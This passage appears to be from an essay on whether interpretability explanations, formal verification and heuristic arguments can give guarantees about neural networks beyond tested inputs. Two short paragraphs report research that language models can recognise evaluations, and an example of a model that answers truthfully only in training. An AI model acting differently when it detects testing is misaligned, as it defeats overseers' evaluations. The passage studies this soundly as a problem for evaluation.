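Another approach is to assume that some causal relation stays invariant while everything else about the inputs may change. For example, a model might use the dose of a blood-thinning drug and the colour of a patient's wristband to predict whether the patient will bleed heavily during surgery. The drug causes bleeding, while the wristband has no effect on it, though nurses tend to give red ones to patients they are worried about. The figures below are invented.

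| | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting from the wristband | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Accuracy when predicting from the dose | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a model can use only the wristband or the dose, ordinary training on pooled data from A and B will select the wristband, which is right 90% of the time on average. Invariance-based training selects the dose because its relation to the outcome is the same at every hospital in the training data. This method assumes that P(outcome | C, e) is the same for every hospital e, where C is the set of causes. At the new hospital, where a red wristband means an allergy, the model that uses the dose is still right 80% of the time.

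This assumption can justify predictions where a bounded ratio cannot. If no patient at hospital A or B had both a low dose and a red wristband, that combination had zero probability in testing, so the ratio has no bound if future patients have it. A model that ignores wristbands can still make predictions for those patients, because both hospitals had patients on low doses. If neither hospital used very high doses, predictions for them also require assuming that the relation continues beyond the range of the data.

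Data from A and B can refute the assumption but can't establish it. If nurses at both hospitals had used red wristbands in the same way, the wristband would have looked just as invariant as the dose. We need medical knowledge, or data from a hospital that uses wristbands differently, to learn that they don't cause bleeding.

Invariance-based training has a mixed record. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which methods designed to generalise to new domains often did no better than ordinary training under realistic shifts. That result counts against the methods more than against the assumption, because an invariant relation may exist even if training on a handful of environments fails to find it.

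Some methods make the wrong thing invariant by training a network so that its internal activations have the same distribution on source and target inputs. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) shows how this can fail when a network has to tell cats from dogs. If the activations match exactly, the network has to answer "dog" for the same share of pictures in both sets. Suppose dogs make up half of the source and three quarters of the target. A network that is perfect on the source will then answer "dog" for only half of the target pictures, so it can be right on at most 75% of them.

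### A future that reacts to the model

All of these bounds assume that the distribution of future inputs does not depend on the model, but people respond to a model once it is in use. Spammers change their messages when a filter blocks them, and people who want a chatbot to break its rules keep rewording their requests until one works. If failures had a total probability of three in a million during testing, and an attacker finds one and sends nothing else, the failure rate in the attacker's requests is 100%. B would then have to be at least 333,000, so assuming B = 100 would be wrong for that user. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is little help in predicting how long a determined person needs to find a failure.

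A model's outputs can also change its later inputs. When a language model works as an agent on a task with many steps, each input contains the results of its earlier actions. If the bound of three in a million held at every step, a task of 1,000 steps would go wrong at most about 0.3% of the time. But after one unusual action, the agent may face a situation that the tests did not cover, where the bound no longer applies. Because the inputs depend on f, nobody can specify their distribution without knowing how the model behaves.

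When data change over time, one remedy is to keep correcting the model's margin of error. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that tracks coverage, which is how often the model's sets of possible answers include the correct one. The method compares coverage so far with the target and adjusts the margin accordingly. It needs a steady supply of correct answers and reacts only after errors have occurred. In Lee's experiments, it restored average coverage after a severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

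A language model may also be able to tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models have since been released, and asking a model directly does not show how often it would notice a test unprompted.

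If a model can tell tests from real use, test inputs and later inputs are not exchangeable, because no rule could separate exchangeable inputs better than chance. According to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, one can estimate the divergence d between two sets of inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. If a rule in H flags 80% of tests and 20% of real uses, ½d is at least 0.6, so the bound on the error in use is above 60%.

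A model that recognises tests may still behave the same way in tests and in real use. But if its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, as in Christiano's example of a model that gives true answers only in training, passing a million tests may be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Replaying records of real requests makes tests harder to recognise. This works less well for agents, because the people and websites in a recording cannot respond to an action that the original agent never took.

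### How an explanation could weaken the assumption

Every prediction about untested inputs depends on some assumption about how they resemble past ones. An explanation of the model cannot remove that assumption, but it might let people rely on one that is weaker or easier to check.

The weights of the network that copies the first of ten bits show that the other nine bits cannot affect its answers. Someone who knows this can forecast how often the network will answer TRUE if she knows how often the first bit will be 1, which she can monitor while the network is in use. Without the explanation, she would have to assume something about the distribution of all 1,024 inputs. Barber and colleagues have a related result for conformal prediction, where the loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of the model's errors changes. This change can be far smaller than the change in the inputs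 if the drift is in features that don't matter for the prediction and that the model ignores.

Lee tested whether a much cruder explanation could predict which models a shift would harm. He trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on the following months, and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Although all eight faced the same shift in time, the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard detectors of distribution shift detected a shift in every task, but the size of their readings was almost uncorrelated with the loss (correlation of at most 0.19).

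Before looking at the test data, Lee used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, to calculate how much each model relied on its most important feature. For gradient-boosted models, in which each new decision tree builds on the earlier ones, this share had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss. Models did especially badly when they depended on transaction numbers, which hardly ever recur. There were exceptions, such as a model that lost only 0.1 points although one feature received 43% of the credit. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, which average the answers of many independent decision trees. It was 0.43 for neural networks, which could easily be chance with so few tasks, though Lee thinks that SHAP's approximations for neural networks may have obscured the pattern. A rough account of what a model relies on therefore predicted the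 loss better than measuring the shift did, but the evidence for this is limited to gradient-boosted models.

An explanation also brings its own assumptions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments that change a language model's activations to make it refuse a request. Such an experiment shows that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that it will do the same for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). To extend the claim to new jailbreaks, researchers have to say which causal relations inside the model they expect to stay the same.

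Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example of an ambiguous explanation. A model translates from English into Spanish, and in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron, a single unit of the network, makes the model choose the masculine article "el". "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" describe the neuron equally well on every training sentence, but they give different predictions for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Researchers could decide between the two descriptions by running the model on sentences like that. They might also decide without new sentences, by tracing which earlier units feed into the neuron and with what weights.

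## Can an explanation be turned into a proof?

Someone who traces a neuron's incoming weights to predict its response to a new sentence is making an argument about an untested input. The argument is a proof only if every step holds for all inputs in a stated set. Verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks, already meet this standard for some networks without using any explanation of how the network works.

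### Bounding outputs over a set of inputs

Even a small range of real numbers contains infinitely many values, so a verifier computes with ranges instead of running the network on each value. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts from the lowest and highest values of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could have.

Suppose a network reads the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and reports pneumonia when its output y is above zero. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

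h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

For a scan with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, y is 7 − 3 = 4. We want to prove that y stays above zero if each brightness changes by at most 1, which puts x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 3. Then h₁ lies between 4 + 1 = 5 and 6 + 3 = 9, and h₂ between 4 − 3 = 1 and 6 − 1 = 5. So y is at least 5 − 5 = 0 and at most 9 − 1 = 8.

This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't prove that y is above zero. In fact y is above zero for all these inputs, because it equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 2 and 6. Interval propagation gave a lower bound of 0 because it combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 6, and no input can have both values of x₁.

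One remedy is to split the set. If x₁ is between 4 and 5, h₁ is at least 5 and h₂ at most 4. If x₁ is between 5 and 6, h₁ is at least 6 and h₂ at most 5. In both halves y is at least 1, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to pass formulas in x₁ and x₂ from layer to layer instead of ranges, which gives 2x₂ directly. Passing formulas gets harder when the sum inside a unit can be positive for some inputs and negative for others, because the unit then follows two formulas. The verifier must either use a looser formula that covers both cases or treat them separately, and 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but that they work well in practice.

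### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that year's results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas with splitting. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

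| Network | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same answer for all points near a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
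| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of weights. VGG16 is almost two thousand times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG16 problems. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound, and the vision transformer benchmark also excluded images that a simple method could verify. Even VGG16 is far smaller than models with trillions of weights.

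The input sets are often tiny too. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger sets lead to fewer proofs, even for networks trained to be easier to verify. One such network classified 57% of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of all the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay the same under pixel changes of up to 8/255.

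Verifiers can also have bugs. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but a program that always answered "proven" would have scored just as well, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

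### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most of these proofs cover the neighbourhood of one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead aimed to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of the network to keep the proof short.

The experiment used 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seed, trained on a task called Max-of-K. The network reads K numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. With K = 4 there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and on average the networks got 99.92% of them right. Each network has a single layer with one attention head, a component that gives each position in the sequence a weight and computes a weighted sum of what it reads from them.

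Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed their account on all 151. The head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so a 60 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as a 50 in the same sequence. But in the sequence 59, 59, 60, 59, the 60 gets only about 53% of the total weight, because the other three numbers are only one lower. The part of the network that depends on the order of the numbers has little effect, as does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

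Each proof combines a recipe for calculating a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. The number is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. A wrong explanation can lead to a low guarantee but not a false one, because the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is true. This partly answers the objection that an explanation is worth no more than the evidence for its faithfulness, since the proof removes the need to check faithfulness separately on a sample.

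The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64.

A second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 5, 20, 60, 12, the numbers 5 and 20 are neither the largest nor the last, but they might cause the network to give a wrong answer. If neither would do so when it filled both of their places, a mixture of the two won't either. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking every order. This "cubic" proof, whose number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, certified an average accuracy of 95.3%.

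The remaining 100 strategies avoid checking all of these triples. One step groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the network reads whichever of them would do most harm. Another assumes that the direct path contributes as harmfully as it can, whatever the last number is. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It sets an unexplained part to the value that hurts accuracy most, whereas an ordinary ablation might set it to zero.

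How the worst cases are combined can greatly affect the bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. For one value of y the terms are 0 and 10, and for the other they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but adding each term's minimum gives 0. If researchers know that the second term depends mostly on y, they can move its average for each y into the first term before taking minimums, which recovers the 10. This raised the average bound of one strategy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

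| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Below cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplifies them further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is clearly a good trade-off, since it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows are less impressive. They need almost as many operations as the one in the row above them, because they reduce the computation for the attention scores and the direct path but not for the copying step. The networks' average accuracy is still 99.92%, so the lower figures reflect only what the proofs can establish.

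Across the strategies, shorter proofs relied on more understanding, meaning they left fewer quantities unexplained. Tighter bounds also went with more faithful explanations, so a bound can serve as a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern in which scores depend only on the size of the number. The closer a network's table was to this pattern, the higher its bound tended to be, though even in the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks.

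The cubic proof can also help when the input distribution changes, because it shows which sequences the network must get right, not just what share of them. If someone later uses the network mostly on sequences of large numbers, they can add up the new probabilities of the certified sequences to get a new lower bound on its accuracy without new tests.

The networks in this case are small, with about 8,000 weights and few enough possible inputs to check every one. They also lack the ordinary layers of units that make up much of a language model, and Gross and colleagues could not simplify the copying step much. Later work extended compact proofs to small networks that do contain these layers, trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, or on the operations of finite groups, which generalise such arithmetic.

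### Why small errors compound

In Max-of-K, the explanation accounts for nearly everything the network does. A proof must also cover the rest, which was the main difficulty for Gross and colleagues.

In an invented example of a larger network, each unit adds up 10,000 incoming values, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, and each value contains an unexplained error of up to 0.001. If the signs of these errors are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the errors mostly cancel, and the error in the sum is typically around 0.001. But a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for all the errors adding up in the same direction, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times larger. Each further layer multiplies the worst case by another hundred, so after three layers the proof must allow for an error of 1,000, although the typical error is still about 0.001.

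Something similar happened in the one-layer networks. Their table of attention scores is the product of four matrices (grids of numbers), and it is very close to a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. When the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying, they had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst way. This made their bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices in full, but a compact proof is meant to save that kind of work.

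So a proof needs to show both how the network produces the right answer and why everything else in the network doesn't interfere with it, as in the curve-detector example. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases the errors cancel only because they are unrelated, so no short reason exists. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, an approach that ARC has tried on Max-of-K models.

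### Proving that an explanation is faithful

A proof can also be about an explanation. Researchers usually look for a circuit by ablation on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a verifier, α,β-CROWN. Their method considers the network's parts one by one and removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a small region. Since a verifier normally examines one network, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input and bound the difference between the two outputs.

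They built 100 circuits by each method for four image networks and checked whether each circuit held up throughout its region. Of the circuits found by sampling, 46.5% held up on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but only 9.5% did on images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. All the circuits found with the verifier held up, as the method guarantees, and they were only slightly larger (an average of 19.2 parts instead of 16.5 for CIFAR-10). But finding each CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

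The failures in this test show that a circuit can agree with the model on sampled inputs and still be wrong on inputs very close to them, even without any distribution shift. A circuit failed if it exceeded the tolerance at even one point, so sampled circuits may still be accurate on most inputs.

The values that replace the removed parts also matter. Many researchers use zero or the parts' average values. Hadad and colleagues also tested such circuits with every set of values the removed parts could take as the input varied within a region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the network and the replacement used.

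A network can contain more than one perfectly faithful circuit. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, a network returns x₂, the second of two input bits. One part copies x₂. Two other parts compute x₁ and "x₁ differs from x₂", and combining their outputs also gives x₂ on every input. Both circuits predict the network's outputs perfectly, so the choice between them doesn't matter for a guarantee about outputs, although it might matter to someone who wants to modify the network.

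In this method the verifier establishes the guarantee, and it has to process the network together with a copy of the circuit, so the method scales no better than ordinary verification. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Compact proofs are more promising for large networks because they use the explanation to reduce the amount of computation.

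### Is deduction about networks impossible?

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that proofs about large networks are impossible in principle. He says engineers trust a device when they have a simple theory of how it works and tests support that theory. He imagines a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It may pass 120 tests and fail the next, because the only theory of the calculator is the table. He thinks a large network is in the same position, because its only theory is a list of billions of weights, which can only be used by running the network. He concludes that there is "no deductive way to prove any general property of the device" across a set of inputs, and that neither future engineers nor a superintelligence could overcome this.

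The general argument fails because having many weights doesn't prevent proofs about a network. Interval propagation needs only a few additions to produce a proof in the two-unit example, and α,β-CROWN produced proofs about VGG16, a network with 138 million weights. For particular images and pixel changes, the VGG16 proofs rule out the possibility Worden cites in support of the argument, that an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output.

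The Max-of-K networks also undermine the comparison with the table, because training can leave regularities in the weights that a person can find and use in a proof. In these networks, the 64-by-64 matrix of attention scores turned out to be almost entirely one rising pattern, which helped to shorten proofs about millions of sequences. Someone who saw only a list of the 8,000 weights might miss this pattern and think that no simpler theory exists.

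Worden is mainly concerned with language models and AI agents. Nobody has proved a useful general property of a leading language model's behaviour, and the compact proofs don't show that this will ever be feasible. Compounding errors may support a weaker version of his view, since they suggest that parts of a network may have no short theory. But that version is about how long a proof would be and how tight its bound would be. Researchers can investigate it case by case, and it doesn't follow from the number of weights.

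### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Worden proposes leaving the network unproven and enclosing it in a guardrail, a separate system that can veto its outputs and is simple enough for people to prove things about. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a research programme based on a related idea. The programme calls for a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bound the probability that it doesn't.

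Small versions of this already exist. The control tasks in the competition combine a network with equations for the machine it controls and a set of safety conditions. The verifier must determine whether the conditions hold in every state within set limits, not just near some examples. α,β-CROWN did this for all twelve networks, producing six proofs and six counterexamples.

Critics object that such a proof covers only the world model and the specification, and that both can be wrong about the real environment. Another benchmark, for example, tests the stability of a flying drone. To make verification easier, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs cover the drone as the small network models it, and would cover the real drone only if someone also bounded the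 difference between the two.

The sentence classifiers in the competition raise the same problem for language. They are meant to detect, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Their designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The proofs cover every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a rewording they did not generate may lie outside it. A guarantee about all sentences with the same meaning would require a mathematical definition of when two sentences mean the same thing.

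Worden thinks people are the hardest part to model. A guardrail that vetoes harmful actions would have to predict how people will react to them, so its world model would need to cover social life as well as physics. He also wants the guardrail to be built from conventional software or symbolic rules rather than neural networks, so that people can prove its properties. These two demands are hard to meet together, because no one has a set of rules that predicts human behaviour nearly as reliably as mechanics predicts the motion of a drone.

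One reply is to restrict the environment instead of describing all of it. Worden observes that the safety case for a steam locomotive can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive runs on rails. Likewise, the collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, and their specification can cover wide ranges of all five. The proof still depends on the sensors reporting the aircraft's position correctly, but engineers can test them separately. Restricting the environment works for specialised systems, but not for a general-purpose assistant, which is useful because people can bring it almost any problem.

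Another reply is to admit uncertainty about the world. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that keeps several hypotheses, assigns each a probability and uses them to estimate the risk of an action. The guarantee then doesn't depend on a single description being right. But the estimate will still be misleading if all the hypotheses leave out the same important fact, or if the true one has far too low a probability. As with Goodman's emeralds, the data can't determine which hypotheses to include.

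Some outputs can be proved correct without a world model. If an AI system writes a sorting program along with a proof that the program sorts any list correctly, a small checker can confirm the proof, regardless of how the network produced it. Nobody has to analyse the complex network or predict how people will behave, but this works only where someone can state exactly what the output should do.

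The critics' point about specifications also applies to testing, since a tester needs a standard for what counts as a failure. But a tester can ask doctors to judge a chatbot's medical advice one answer at a time, whereas verification can't start until someone has written down a general rule for good advice.

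## Can an explanation without proof support a firm conclusion?

The short proofs about Max-of-K networks gave loose bounds because they had to allow for small errors combining in the worst way. ARC expects this problem to make provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It proposes estimating the unexplained part of a network instead of bounding it, much as mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate.

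### The argument for going without proof

A proof that excludes such unlikely combinations usually has to show that the network's parts have no hidden relation to each other, and a lack of structure can rarely be proved. Examples include the digits of π and the output of a good cryptographic hash function (a program that scrambles its input into random-looking bits), which nobody can prove to be unbiased.

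Suppose a complicated function returns 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern. After the first hundred numbers, the share of ones so far will almost certainly never fall to 1% or below. But a proof would need to use some regularity in the function, and there is none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suspect that most truths of this kind are unprovable. They think mathematicians can prove so much because simple functions usually do have structure, and because mathematicians avoid subjects where they can't find any.

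Mathematicians nevertheless hold firm opinions about unproved statements. Many of these rest on the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know of no relation between them, we estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B),

and revise this if somebody finds a relation. ARC's final step is to say that a trained network is a mathematical object too, so we could treat its parts as unrelated except where someone has found a relation.

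### A worked estimate

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, or about 1 in 9.2 near 10,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1 in 85. The hundred numbers after 10,000 should then contain about 1.2 pairs.

However, the two events are related in known ways. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x isn't divisible by 3, x + 2 is divisible by 3 half of the time instead of a third, which multiplies its chance of being prime by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and so on. Multiplied together, these factors give about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 1.6 pairs. The actual number is four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009, which isn't very unusual for such a small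 count. Over long ranges, the corrected formula appears to agree with the data. The expected number of pairs also grows without limit, so the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

This probability covers chance but not what Christiano and colleagues call defeasibility, the possibility that a new consideration will overturn the estimate. For example, the uncorrected argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, again with probability 1, until we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

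### How this differs from proving and testing

ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation, meaning a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. Any new argument can change this guess, whereas a valid proof settles a question permanently.

Christiano and colleagues would like a program that does for heuristic arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of X + Y should equal the sum of its estimates of X and Y, and repeating an argument should not change its estimate. They know of no program with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that the program should be unable to predict its own errors, but leaves open how to state this requirement formally. For now, people have to judge heuristic arguments for themselves.

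Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates how a heuristic explanation differs from testing in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He asks what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and find that 600 do. Sampling assumes that the other numbers resemble these and gives an estimate of 60%. A heuristic explanation starts from 50% and treats different numbers as unrelated, so the results change the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, and the overall estimate rises to 50.00001%. It would rise further only if someone found a reason why even counts are more common.

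With these invented results, 60% would be the better guess. Christiano and colleagues likewise find it more convincing to see a circuit output TRUE on 1,000 random inputs than to have a heuristic argument that it nearly always does so, because the test can't miss a key consideration. But they see other advantages in heuristic explanations. Sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ tests to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while an explanation might do it with little computation. An explanation also helps show why the circuit behaves as it does. And if the input distribution changes, we may be able to repeat the calculation with new probabilities, as with the cubic proof.

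### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how much a heuristic explanation explains with surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for it to work. It is comparable to the length of a proof, and the remaining surprise is comparable to the looseness of a bound. Unlike proof length and looseness, the two surprises are both measured in bits, so they can be added.

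ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, using seven AND and OR gates in three layers, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs but its own gates. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Structure pointed out | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
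|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat each of the 256 outputs as a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE. If we assume that the two halves of the circuit are independent and that each is TRUE half of the time, the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 3/4. The remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits. The two halves may well be related, since they receive the same inputs, but we have not yet identified how.

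Where an input enters the circuit, exactly one of the top and bottom halves has a NOT gate. On every later connection, both halves have one or neither does. This pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to specify. The matching inputs to the first layer of gates therefore always have opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one of two matching gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If they are the same kind of gate, the correlation disappears on average. We assume that each gate is independently an AND or an OR with equal probability, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers and is −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both halves are FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4, so the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125.

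Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noticing this takes one bit for each of the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. This explanation is a proof and requires no assumption of independence.

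ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half, so there is probably nothing more to find. In other cases, the best explanation may not be a proof. If the circuit computed a hash function, for example, we could probably do no better than treat its outputs as random.

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and saves only 15.08, so an automatic search that kept only large improvements would have discarded it, even though the full explanation depends on it.

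The bit counts also depend on a reference class, the set of alternatives that could have occurred. If each gate could have been any of the 16 two-input gates, noticing the final OR would take 4 bits instead of 1 and the seven pairs would take 28 instead of 7, bringing the total to 47 bits instead of 23. A reader of ARC's post asked whether choosing a standard reference class was the main difficulty. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replied that the example uses a single reference class, but that ARC wants to allow others, including subjective ones that match no precise probability distribution. He admitted that much of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal. The choice matters little in this example, because 47 bits is still less than half of the roughly 110 bits for the final OR gate alone. It would matter more when two explanations have similar scores, like the two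 at about 107 bits.

ARC has also tried a heuristic explanation on the Max-of-K model. Gabriel Wu's version roughly follows the analysis in the cubic proof, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. However, unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can be too high, and for a language model nobody could check the estimate by brute force.

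### The no-coincidence principle

Heuristic explanations will work for networks only if there are reasons for the surprising things networks do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that any apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

Gowers's principle is different from Hume's principle that nature is uniform. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, inductive reasoning would lead us to expect the same share among later digits. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, and that reason might also show that the excess will end.

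In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC states a version that mathematicians could prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. About a thousand of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly

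e^(−2ⁿ) = e^(−1024),

or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have property P, such as the one that flips every bit, but they have an obvious structure. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint, such that

- for every circuit with property P, the program accepts some hint;
- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no hint.

The hint is meant to identify the structure responsible for P. If 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists reject this claim. With 99%, the program only has to recognise some structure that could make P true, rather than determine whether P is true.

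The conjecture is still open. ARC first tried the same idea on the number of triangles in random networks of points and lines. That version is true, but for a reason too simple to be much evidence about circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the circuit conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of them would also refute the original. The figure of e^(−2ⁿ) depends on Gowers's conjecture that no efficient test can tell deep random reversible circuits from truly random shuffles. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) still describes Gowers's conjecture as unproved.

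Neyman reports that small circuits with property P had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

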